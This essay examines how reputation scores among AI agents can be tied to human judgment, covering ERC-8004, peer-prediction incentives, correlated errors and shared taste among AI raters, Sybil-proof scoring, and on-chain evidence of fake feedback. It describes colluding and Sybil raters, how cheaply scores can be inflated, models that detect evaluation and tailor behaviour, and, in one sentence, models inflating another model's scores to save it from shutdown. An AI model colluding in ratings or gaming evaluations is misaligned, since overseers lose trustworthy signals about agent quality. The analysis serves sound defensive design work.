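# Anchoring AI-to-AI reputation networks to human judgment

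## What a reputation network of AI agents is and what anchors it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans its own steps, uses software tools and hands parts of its work to other programs. A reputation network is a set of such agents, the ratings they give one another or one another's work (peer ratings), and a rule that turns those ratings into a score for each agent. The scores help an agent decide which agents to hire and how closely to check their work. A network can run on peer ratings alone, very fast and without human review, but its scores may then differ greatly from what people would conclude if they reviewed the work themselves. Human anchoring means tying the scores to human judgment.

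Agents need reputations because they increasingly deal with unfamiliar agents. A company that builds all its own agents knows what they can do, but an assistant that books a trip for its user may have to hire a visa-checking agent from a firm it has never dealt with. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find and message one another, but neither establishes whether one agent should rely on another.

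The assistant could check everything the stranger sends back, and for some work that is easy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should delegate work, points out that code with tests or a mathematical proof needs hardly any trust, while open-ended research needs either a highly trusted worker or expensive oversight. Agents also delegate in chains. If the visa agent passes half the job to a translation agent, the assistant has no contract with the translator and knows about its work only from the visa agent's report. A public record of the translator's earlier jobs may be the only independent evidence the assistant can realistically get.

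### The parts of the network

A reputation network needs identities to attach ratings to. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that a name or a wallet address is not enough, and that an identity should tie together the operator, the address of the service, the model version, the authority over a wallet, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. Without the model version, an operator could swap a strong model for a cheap one under the same name and keep the ratings the strong model earned.

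Ratings can be scores, pass-or-fail marks or measured quantities such as uptime, and some are checked much more thoroughly than others. The aggregation rule determines how those differences affect an agent's reputation. In an example from Chishti, Oyinloye and Li's *AgentReputation* (2026), someone needs a security audit of a contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with the audit results confirmed by human experts. A single overall score will probably rank the first agent higher, but a rule that keeps a separate record for each type of work and gives more weight to stricter checks will favor the newer one.

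People and agents then base decisions on the score. Chishti and colleagues want it to determine which agent gets a job, which data and tools that agent may use, and how closely others check its output. Agents with no history are a problem for any such scheme. For these agents, they suggest collateral, restricted first jobs and demonstration tasks, but they leave open which mix works best. Their paper is a proposal and includes no experiments.

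### What a rating contains: ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard that puts these parts into a running system on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that runs small programs called contracts. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first drafted *ERC-8004* in August 2025 as an extension of Agent2Agent, and it went live on 29 January 2026. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. The Validation Registry is meant to hold independent checks, for instance from validators who re-run the job with their own money at stake, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live deployment of it by 13 May 2026.

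A feedback record lists the agent, the client's address, a number, how many decimal places the number has, and two free-form tags for what it measures. It can also link to a longer file, which may include proof that the client paid for the service, but this proof is optional. Because the tags are free-form, the number can measure very different things. For example, SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* records an uptime of 99.77% as 9977 with two decimals, and a response time of 560 milliseconds as 560 with no decimals. Averaging those two would be meaningless, so anyone who wants a score must first decide which records to count. The explorer in Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* documentation counts only records with a recognised tag and a value between 0 and 100.

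Anyone with an Ethereum wallet may write a record, except the agent's owner and approved operators. The contract takes the client's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can write in someone else's name without stealing their key. It requires no deposit or minimum wallet age, Quicknode notes, so an owner can get around the ban on rating their own agent by opening a second wallet. Only the author of a record can revoke it, and the revoked record stays visible.

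The client can be a person or an agent. SATI describes catalogues that let logged-in users give one to five stars and then publish the result as feedback, with one star as 20 and two as 40. A person's considered opinion and the output of a script therefore arrive in the same form, and no required field tells them apart. (Ratings between agents are still rare in practice, according to a forum post, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which found that ordinary wallet accounts write most of the feedback.)

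The standard leaves most of the aggregation to others. An earlier revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, includes a function that averages an agent's feedback, with a warning that the unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, in which one party secretly runs many identities. Xiong and colleagues' findings support that warning, as they concluded that the registry as deployed cannot function as a trust signal. To reduce the risk, the reader can supply a list of reviewers, and the function counts only their feedback. But the result then depends on who chooses the reviewers and on what grounds.

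### Reputation, trust and authority

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that a delegator (whoever hands out the task) sets for each task. For example, a delegator might require a score of 0.7 to draft an email and 0.95 to move money, so an agent with a score of 0.85 could draft the email but not make the transfer. A more cautious delegator could refuse the agent both tasks based on the same history.

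In their scheme, an agent's authority grows with its reputation. Low-trust agents work under transaction caps and mandatory oversight, while high-reputation agents work with minimal intervention. A sudden fall in an agent's score cancels its permissions all along the delegation chain. Checking takes a lot of effort, and this scheme reduces it. But the agents with the best scores also get the least scrutiny, so an undeserved high score can last a long time. An agent may even get one without fraud. Tomašev and colleagues mention agents that inflate their records by accepting only easy jobs.

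Reputation can increase cooperation among AI agents with no human involved. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let twenty language-model agents rate and gossip about one another. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating the other, settled at 93%, compared with 9% without the reputation system. However, *CoopEval*, a comparison of four kinds of mechanism, found contracts and mediation the most effective. The agents in the 2025 study also wrote the reputations themselves, so their cooperation doesn't show that people would have given them the same scores.

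### Human anchors

A human anchor is any input from human judgment that the AI agents' ratings cannot override and that must affect the scores. Reports from an expert panel meet only the first condition if they are never used in the scores. Human ratings can also affect the scores and still be overridden, as happens in a plain average. Suppose 1,000 AI ratings of an agent average 90 out of 100, while ten people who used it give an average of 50. The mean of all 1,010 ratings is 89.6, so the human ratings barely change the score. If the designers reserve half the weight for people, however few they are, the score is 70, and no number of additional AI ratings can raise it above 75.

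Mixing human ratings into the score in this way is one form of anchor. It corrects the score directly, on the same scale. It needs a steady supply of human ratings for every agent and every type of work, and small samples make the score unstable. If ten human raters together carry half the weight, one person who gives 0 instead of 100 lowers the score by five points, a hundred times as much as a single AI rater can.

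Another form is the pre-trusted node, or seed, which is a participant that people have vetted and from which trust can start. Agents that a seed rates well gain some standing, and the agents they rate well gain some in turn. A group of fake identities that praise only each other gains none, however large it is. People do most of their work once, when they vet the seeds, so each rating takes little human effort. The drawback is that a few participants decide who gets in, and the network can't tell a good newcomer whom no seed has reached from a fraud.

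The remaining form is the spot check, or audit, in which a person independently assesses an item that an AI agent has already rated. Since both judge the same piece of work, an audit measures the gap between the agent's rating and the person's verdict. Agents that expect audits also have a reason to rate honestly. Audits take more human time as the number of ratings grows. If agents produce 10,000 ratings a day and people audit 2% of them at ten minutes each, the 200 daily audits take about 33 hours of work.

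It also matters who picks the items that people review. Under the dispute procedure that Tomašev and colleagues describe, a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it in time and posts a bond. A panel of human experts or AI agents rules on challenges that software cannot settle. Two colluding agents would never challenge each other, so no person would see their work. Even an independent panel does not anchor reputations to human judgment if its members are all AI agents.

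### Two hard cases

Suppose people test an AI auditor on 500 items, find that it agrees with expert reviewers, and let it audit the network alone for the next year. The auditor is partly a human anchor. It qualifies as a pre-trusted node, because people decided to rely on it and no peer rating can overturn that decision, but its verdicts don't qualify as spot checks, because no human has assessed the items it audits during that year.

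This distinction matters because the operator may update the model during the year, and the network may take on types of work that the 500 items never covered. The original result is also open to doubt. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models tailored their behaviour to the test. Because the scores would otherwise rest on a judgment about a system that may no longer exist, the auditor should remain a seed only while people are prepared to repeat the test and remove the auditor if it fails.

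In the other case, a person takes part in every decision. A reviewer sees the AI's recommendation and clicks "approve", as they have for the last 3,000 items. This is formally human input, but the verdicts copy the AI ratings and every score would be the same without the reviewer, so it fails the definition. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to happen when requests for approval arrive too often, and they warn against putting experts into a delegation chain merely to absorb the liability. They propose letting routine items through and requiring a written justification or manual intervention where uncertainty is high.

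A careful reviewer of an excellent AI would leave nearly the same record of 3,000 approvals, so agreement alone cannot show whether a reviewer was careful. To find out, someone would have to collect the reviewer's verdict before showing the AI's recommendation, or include some items with known faults and see whether the reviewer catches them.

### A network of five

A network of five participants illustrates the problem an anchor is meant to solve. H is the seed, a participant that people have vetted. A and B are honest agents that do decent work and report what they find. M1 and M2 are colluders that rate only each other. If A and B receive honest ratings of around 80 while M1 and M2 give each other 100, a plain average puts the colluders at the top. Their ratings alone don't reveal the collusion, because two superb agents that happened to work only with each other would produce the same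 numbers. H's standing, however, doesn't depend on ratings. If all trust has to start from H, M1 and M2 receive none unless a participant whom that trust reaches rates them well.

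## Why agreement among AI raters does not show what humans would say

A score of 100 from M2 is weak evidence about M1, because M1 rates M2 highly in return. Fifty agents with no ties to M1 can also give it the same score for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. They may all judge by the same superficial feature, repeat the same mistake or prefer the same style. A network of AI raters can produce fifty ratings in seconds, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

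### Paying raters to agree

Peer prediction is a family of rules for rewarding raters when nobody can look up the right answer. A rater's reward depends on how its report relates to other raters' reports. In the simplest version, a rater earns a reward when its report matches another rater's. The designers hope that raters who want to match will find it easiest to report the truth.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed why this can fail. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay properly, which takes effort and gives a noisy but useful idea of its quality. Or the student can glance at its length and formatting. In their model the glance costs nothing, has no relation to quality and gives every student the same impression. Their argument rests on four premises:

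1. The system computes each rater's reward from the raters' reports and nothing else.
2. Its designer doesn't know in advance how honest ratings are distributed, so the same rule has to work for any distribution.
3. Raters can observe at least two things about each item, and the rule would let them coordinate on either one.
4. Observing quality takes more effort than observing the other thing.

For any such rule, there are therefore situations in which every rater does better if they all report a feature that is easy to check than if they all report honestly. Suppose the rule can sustain two patterns of reports, A and B, and A pays every rater at least as much as B. Suppose also that essay lengths in a course follow pattern A and honest grades follow pattern B. Students who report length earn A's payment. Honest students are worse off because they earn B's payment, which is no higher, and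 have to read the essays. The rule can't correct for this because it uses only the reports, which don't show which pattern concerns quality. If reading took no effort, honest rating might tie with reporting length, but no rule could guarantee that honest rating always pays best.

For example, suppose AI agents rate research reports as good or bad. Half the reports are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. An agent that reads carefully reaches the right verdict 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the others. Each match with another rater earns an agent 1 point, and the effort of careful reading is equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Two careful readers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

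| What all the raters do | They agree with each other | They are right | Net pay for matching | Net pay with chance matches subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 82% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Call every report good | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Call long reports good | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The raters who go by length agree perfectly but are right half the time, which is no better than chance. An agent that starts to read carefully while the others go by length matches them on half the reports and earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 instead of 1. No agent gains by switching alone, so game theorists would call this an equilibrium. It is uninformative because the ratings contain no information about quality. Careful reading by all the agents is also an equilibrium, but the agents earn less.

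The last column shows a well-known repair. Some rules subtract the matches expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. This removes the reward for the laziest strategy, calling everything good, but not for rating by length, because length varies from report to report just as quality does. Doubling the rewards doesn't help either, since the careful readers then earn 0.44 and the others earn 1.

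Gao and colleagues prove that bad situations exist for every rule of this kind, but not that raters will end up in them. In several of the experiments with people that they cite, participants reported honestly, but in one they colluded on uninformative answers. Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant. They argue that this requires fewer checks when raters are paid a flat fee for unchecked reports than when they are paid for agreement.

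Agents in a reputation network may receive standing instead of money, but the argument still applies if the network gives more weight to raters who agree with the rest. Even without an incentive, AI raters may agree on the easy-to-judge feature because their training has given them the same habits.

### Models make the same mistakes

If different models made unrelated mistakes, they would rarely agree on a wrong rating, so agreement would be strong evidence that the rating was right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second dataset, with 349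 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even after the researchers adjusted for company. A network that admits only the most accurate raters may therefore get less independent raters.

These shared errors also affect ratings directly. Kim and colleagues had one model act as judge, using its answers as the answer key for the others, so a model that repeated the judge's mistake got credit for it. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In a reputation network, this would make poor and excellent agents look more alike than they are.

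Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured AI raters directly against human judgment. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and a model made an error whenever it departed from their majority. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of raters:

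k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more AI raters with the same correlation, 0.391, could never provide the equivalent of more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent raters. Human annotators aren't fully independent either, but Kohli's corresponding figure for them is 5.8.

The majority vote of the nine models matched the human majority on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model matched it on 71.8%. Nine independent raters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent raters. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

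A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In a test of fifteen models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If agents had been judged by agreement with the majority, one that followed it would have looked more reliable than one that was right more often.

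Raters' confidence probably doesn't help much in finding their shared mistakes, though the evidence is thin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found that both gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence. That finding is based on only twelve questions, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

All of these tests use questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas rating an agent's work is usually more open-ended. The tests show that AI raters are far from independent, but the effective number of votes in a particular network could be higher or lower than Kohli's 2.2.

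### Models share a taste for AI writing

AI raters can also differ from people when no rater has made a factual mistake. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote their own description of each item, then chose between the human version and an AI version. Each pair appeared in both orders, because many models tend to favour either the first or the second option. For the papers, the prompt limited the length of the AI abstracts, which would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the human ones.

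On average, the models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time. Human readers, who did not know which description was GPT-4's, chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for paper abstracts (78% against 61%) and film summaries (70% against 58%), and it disappeared when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the film summaries (56% against 57%). The human percentages are rough because they come from only thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of text, but the gap on products is large enough that this probably doesn't matter much there.

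Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objects that the texts carried no author labels, so the models may not have recognised AI authorship. This affects whether to call the result discrimination against humans, but it makes little difference to a reputation network, because an agent that describes its work in the preferred style would get better ratings for the same work, whatever the reason for the preference. Style is also close to the free signal in Gao and colleagues' model, since every AI rater can detect it without checking anything.

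One might hope to cancel this out by mixing raters from different companies. That would work if each model preferred its own writing, but Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data and found no clear sign of it. Because the same five models wrote and chose the texts, he could compare how often a model chose its own text with what its general liking for AI text would predict. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would very probably have detected a difference of five points. All five models liked the same thing: each of them chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he declares this interest. He worked from public data.)

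The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and other studies do find that AI judges favour models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, found a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 points even though no judge scored its own output. Judges' preference for their own output seems to vary more. Yang and colleagues tested twenty judges on answers of equal quality, and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked their own down. A panel of models from different families should therefore reduce some of the family bias, but it would not remove the preferences that all the families share.

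### Raters that can see other ratings

Feedback under ERC-8004 is public, so the fiftieth agent to rate M1 can look up the first forty-nine ratings. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, studied how such information affects AI judges. A model answered a question, read the opinions of six named, fictional people and answered again. Six AI judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the opinions and once with them. The answer was the same both times, so any systematic difference between the ratings came from the judge.

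The opinions changed the ratings in different directions for different models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six opinions were correct and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. Simple herding therefore doesn't explain the effect, and an operator couldn't remove it with one correction for all raters.

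The model that answered the questions was easier to mislead than to help. Its answers endorsed a chosen false claim at a measured rate of 14.2% with no opinions, 32.6% with six wrong opinions, and 9.0% with six correct ones.

Guerra and colleagues sensibly suggest that judges could rate an answer blind before they see any discussion. A network could do this by keeping ratings sealed until every rater has submitted one. But the judges were unreliable even when they rated blind. The four open-weight judges agreed only weakly with each other (0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time.

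Raters can disagree this much without being independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten AI judges whose chance-corrected agreement was only 0.20, and found that shared errors made them equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges. By the formula above, an average error correlation of about 0.2 is enough to produce this reduction. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

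### Telling error, taste and collusion apart

Suppose five AI raters give a translation agent about 90, while its human clients give it 60. The raters may have made the same error, may share a taste that the clients lack, or may have colluded. The scores look the same in each case, but the operator can vary the conditions and see whether the ratings change.

If the raters have all misread the same legal term, they believe the translation is accurate, and showing them a correct reference translation should lower their ratings. Guerra and colleagues' results suggest that this can work well. When they gave the judges the correct answer, the average gap between ratings of right and wrong answers grew from 1.59 to 3.30 points on the five-point scale.

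A reference won't help much if the raters simply like polished prose. In that case the operator can have someone rewrite the translation in a plainer style with the same content and see whether its rating falls. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. However, a lower rating shows only that style affects the raters. The clients may like polish too, as Laurito and colleagues' human readers did when they chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time. The operator still has to ask people to find out how far their tastes differ from the raters'.

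Colluders give a high rating because of who did the work, so their ratings should fall when the operator hides the translator's name. Hiding the name can fail to expose colluders who put a secret mark in the text, and it can't distinguish several conspirators from one party running several fake raters. It also detects favouritism that nobody arranged. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes an experiment in which models inflated another model's evaluation scores to save it from being shut down, without being told to or rewarded for it.

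The agents that rated reports by length don't exactly fit any of these descriptions. They know that length is irrelevant, and they don't need a secret agreement because each of them does what pays. A different payment rule could change their behaviour, but it wouldn't help with raters who sincerely share an error or a taste, so better incentives alone can't anchor a network to human judgment.

### The case for peer ratings

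Agreement among correlated raters still provides some evidence that a label is right. Kohli's nine models were right on 72.0% of all items but on 90.9% of the items where they were unanimous. Nine independent raters would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous items, so anyone who treats the models as independent would expect about one error in ten thousand unanimous labels, when the actual rate was about one in eleven.

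Peer ratings can also rank agents sensibly. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) studied twelve AI agents that wrote tasks, solved them and rated each other. Peer scores aligned strongly with measured accuracy on TruthfulQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, peer scores tracked accuracy better than the agents' ratings of themselves did. The questions in both sets have right answers, and the paper presents its method as a way to study AI raters, not as a replacement for human adjudication.

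Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* that Gao and colleagues' theoretical model makes peer prediction look worse than it is, because it fixes the payments in advance and assumes that careless raters all see the same thing. In their simulations, five of fifty raters judge each task, and a rater who makes no effort reports random noise. In these simulations, simple agreement scores motivate raters at a moderate level of effort better than checking 60% of the tasks against the truth.

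The disagreement depends mostly on what careless raters do. If they answer at random, two raters who haven't examined the work will often disagree, so a high rate of agreement is good evidence that they examined it. If they all follow the same easily judged feature, they can agree without examining the work, and agreement is no longer evidence that they did. The studies of shared errors and shared taste suggest that AI raters are closer to the second case. Xu and colleagues accept that such low-effort signals could support a very strong critique of peer prediction. They give the example that people can judge how authoritative an AI's answer sounds more easily than whether it is true. Much of their criticism concerns Gao and colleagues' comparison of audit rates, and it does not refute the proof about low-effort signals.

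Some newer schemes try to deal with low-effort signals directly. Xu and colleagues describe one by Kong and Schoenebeck that assumes a hierarchy, in which a rater who makes more effort also knows what the less careful raters will report. It rewards careful raters for predicting those ratings. In the earlier example, an agent that has read a research report can also see that it is long, so it can predict the lazy ratings and still give its own verdict. The assumption is plausible for length and style, but the scheme doesn't deal with a mistake that every rater makes, because then even the most careful rater has nothing better to report.

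On some tasks, AI ratings may already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Żatuchin cites a 2026 study by Philipp and colleagues, *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution*, which compared nine AI judges with physicians on clinical questions. A network could reasonably let AI raters do most of the rating on such a task, although judges in the GPT and Gemma families favoured models from their own families by 6.6 and 11.5 points. But Philipp and colleagues could make the comparison only because physicians had assessed the same material. Agreement among the nine judges could not have shown whether they agreed with physicians.

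## Fake identities and bought ratings

The nine different models that Kohli tested were worth only about two independent votes. In an open network, nine raters may be even less independent, because one person may own all nine wallets. This is a Sybil attack, and it works because a scoring rule uses only the identities, with no information about who controls them. A party can also buy good ratings, with cash or a discount, from raters who really are separate. Bought ratings probably cost more than fake ones, but they are harder to detect because only the payments connect the raters.

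### Why a rule can't treat all identities alike

A scoring rule is Sybil-proof if no participant can do better by adding fake identities. Loiseau's (2016) *Network Economics* lecture slides distinguish two versions. Under a value-Sybil-proof rule, none of the attacker's identities can get a higher score than the attacker would have had alone. Under a rank-Sybil-proof rule, none of them can tie with or outrank a participant who would otherwise have ranked above the attacker. In both versions, the attacker can create any number of identities, have them rate one another, and divide among them the ratings it receives from honest participants. It can't forge ratings from those participants.

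Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that a symmetric rule can't be Sybil-proof. A rule is symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of ratings, so that two participants who swap names and ratings also swap scores. A plain average is symmetric, and so is the basic form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them. (A rule that gives everyone the same score escapes the result, but nobody could use it to choose an agent.)

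The proof works by copying. In the five-member network from the first section, H, A and B rate one another, while M1 and M2 rate only each other. Suppose a symmetric rule ranks A above M1.

1. The party behind M1 creates three new identities, H′, A′ and B′.
2. It has them rate one another exactly as H, A and B do.
3. The network now contains two identical groups. Swapping H with H′, A with A′ and B with B′ would leave the pattern of ratings unchanged.
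4. The rule must therefore give A′ the same score as A.
5. The party behind M1 controls A′, so it now has an identity level with A.

The attack doesn't require any honest agent to rate a fake. If honest agents have already rated M1, the attacker can copy the whole network, including M1, and the argument still holds. The attacker may also need fewer identities than this. According to Loiseau, no symmetric rule is rank-Sybil-proof, even against attackers who can add only one identity.

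A′ is newer than A, so age can help tell the copies apart for a while. But an attacker can create the copies early and wait, and relying on age would hurt honest newcomers in the meantime.

### What a starting point changes

The copying argument fails if the rule measures trust from a chosen participant. If all trust starts at H, then H and H′ are no longer interchangeable, however similar their ratings are.

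One rule of this kind, max-flow, treats each rating as a pipe whose width equals the rating. An agent's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from H. Suppose A mistakenly gives M1 a rating of 10, and no other honest participant rates M1 or its fakes. M1 then creates 1,000 fakes and gives each of them a rating of 100. All flow to the fakes must pass through the pipe from A to M1, so no fake can score more than 10, which M1 already had.

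Loiseau lists max-flow as value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof. An agent can still overtake a rival whose trust flows through it by cutting off that flow. PathRank, which scores agents by the shortest route from the starting point, has both properties. An attacker can lengthen only the routes that run through its own identities, and the agents at the far end of those routes already rank below it.

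This is the formal case for an anchor. The starting point has to come from outside the ratings, because a symmetric method of choosing it from the ratings could just as easily choose a copy. It doesn't have to come from people, though, since an agent could measure trust from itself, and the resulting scores could be Sybil-proof even if no person had looked at the work. The reason to start from people is that AI raters share errors and tastes, as discussed in the previous section.

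Sybil-proofness is also a fairly narrow guarantee. Each of the 1,000 fakes in the example can have a score of 10, so M1 gets 1,000 votes if the network gives a vote to everyone who scores at least 10. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) aims to tolerate Sybils.

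### ERC-8004 on three ledgers

The raw average of an agent's ERC-8004 feedback counts every record equally, so it has no starting point. Averaging only the feedback from chosen reviewers would break this symmetry, but according to Xiong and colleagues, the services meant to identify which reviewers to choose don't exist yet.

They collected every identity and feedback event on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base ledgers. The data run from the standard's launch on each ledger, in late January or early February 2026, to 13 May. They also collected the linked files, the transaction fees and the payments made through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments between programs.

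| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of writing one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
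| Feedback written by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base have a valid registration file that names at least one service.

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a trustworthy score:

- **Commensurability:** the numbers in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
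- **Robustness:** a hostile minority can't move the score wherever it likes.
- **Groundedness:** each record reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- **Economic soundness:** manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry meets none of them. The first failure doesn't require any dishonesty. On Ethereum, nineteen records carry the tag "review", with a median score of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, apparently because some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100. A perfect 5 out of 5 therefore counts for far less than a mediocre 60 out of 100, even in an average of records with the same tag.

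To measure groundedness, Xiong and colleagues counted a record as having evidence if its linked file declared either a payment or a specific task. Almost none did. Honest reviewers may not bother to attach proof, so the team also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made a payment of the type that x402 uses, to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. A reviewer could have used a free service or paid another way, so this doesn't prove that the other 94.9% of the feedback is invented, but nobody can tie it to an x402 purchase.

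### The price of a good score

The contract accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, so a single record can move an average almost anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one record of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. A reader can prevent this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100. The attacker then has to add several top ratings, and the number is easy to calculate.

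Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the attacker wants to raise the average to a threshold τ by adding k ratings at the maximum value, v. The new average is the sum of all the ratings divided by their number, so the attacker needs

(nm + kv) / (n + k) ≥ τ

Multiplying both sides by n + k and moving the terms with k to one side gives

k(v − τ) ≥ n(τ − m)

and therefore

k = n(τ − m) / (v − τ), rounded up to a whole number.

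If an agent has 200 ratings that average 70 out of 100, an attacker needs 200 × 20 / 10 = 400 top ratings to raise the average to a threshold of 90. At the median fee on Base, these ratings cost $1.08.

Real agents are much easier targets because they have so few ratings, an average of 2.0 per rated agent on Ethereum and 4.3 on Base. If an agent has four ratings that average 88, the formula gives 0.8, so one top rating is enough and lifts the average to 90.4. On all three ledgers, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed just one top rating to reach 90. That costs between $0.0027 and $0.055. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the ledger, needed five or fewer. (These counts cover only tags with at least ten records that seem to use a scale from 0 to 100.)

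With fees this low, the copying argument also applies in practice. At the median fee, an attacker could reproduce every feedback record on Base for about $330, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of an attack with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one payment they could attribute, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the median attack. I wouldn't put much weight on the ratio, since past income doesn't show how much a better score would bring in. But when an attack costs about a quarter of a cent, almost any gain makes it worthwhile.

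### Who wrote the feedback

Low prices show that manipulation is possible. To find out whether it happens, Xiong and colleagues examined who had funded the reviewers' wallets. Somebody usually has to send a new wallet some of the ledger's own currency so that it can pay fees. The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on back to a root. They grouped reviewers with a common root into a cluster, even if the reviewers worked on different ledgers. The members of these clusters are the flagged reviewers in the table.

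The share of reviewers flagged can be misleading. BSC has the lowest share, 59.2% (45 of 76 reviewers), but those 45 wrote 96.3% of all the feedback there. Without the flagged feedback, more than three quarters of the rated agents on BSC and Base have no feedback left to compute a score from.

Among agents that still had some feedback after the flagged records were removed, those records had raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points. The increase was almost 16 points for agents with a valid file and a declared service, which a client would be most likely to hire. On BSC the flagged records had lowered the median score by 9 points, and on Base they had hardly changed it. One funder on BSC backed twenty reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of those records had a score of 70. Xiong and colleagues argue that such patterns fit automated feedback better than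 independent reviews. That seems right, but the motive is unclear, because 70 is an odd score to choose for promoting an agent.

Other cases look much more like deliberate fakery. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

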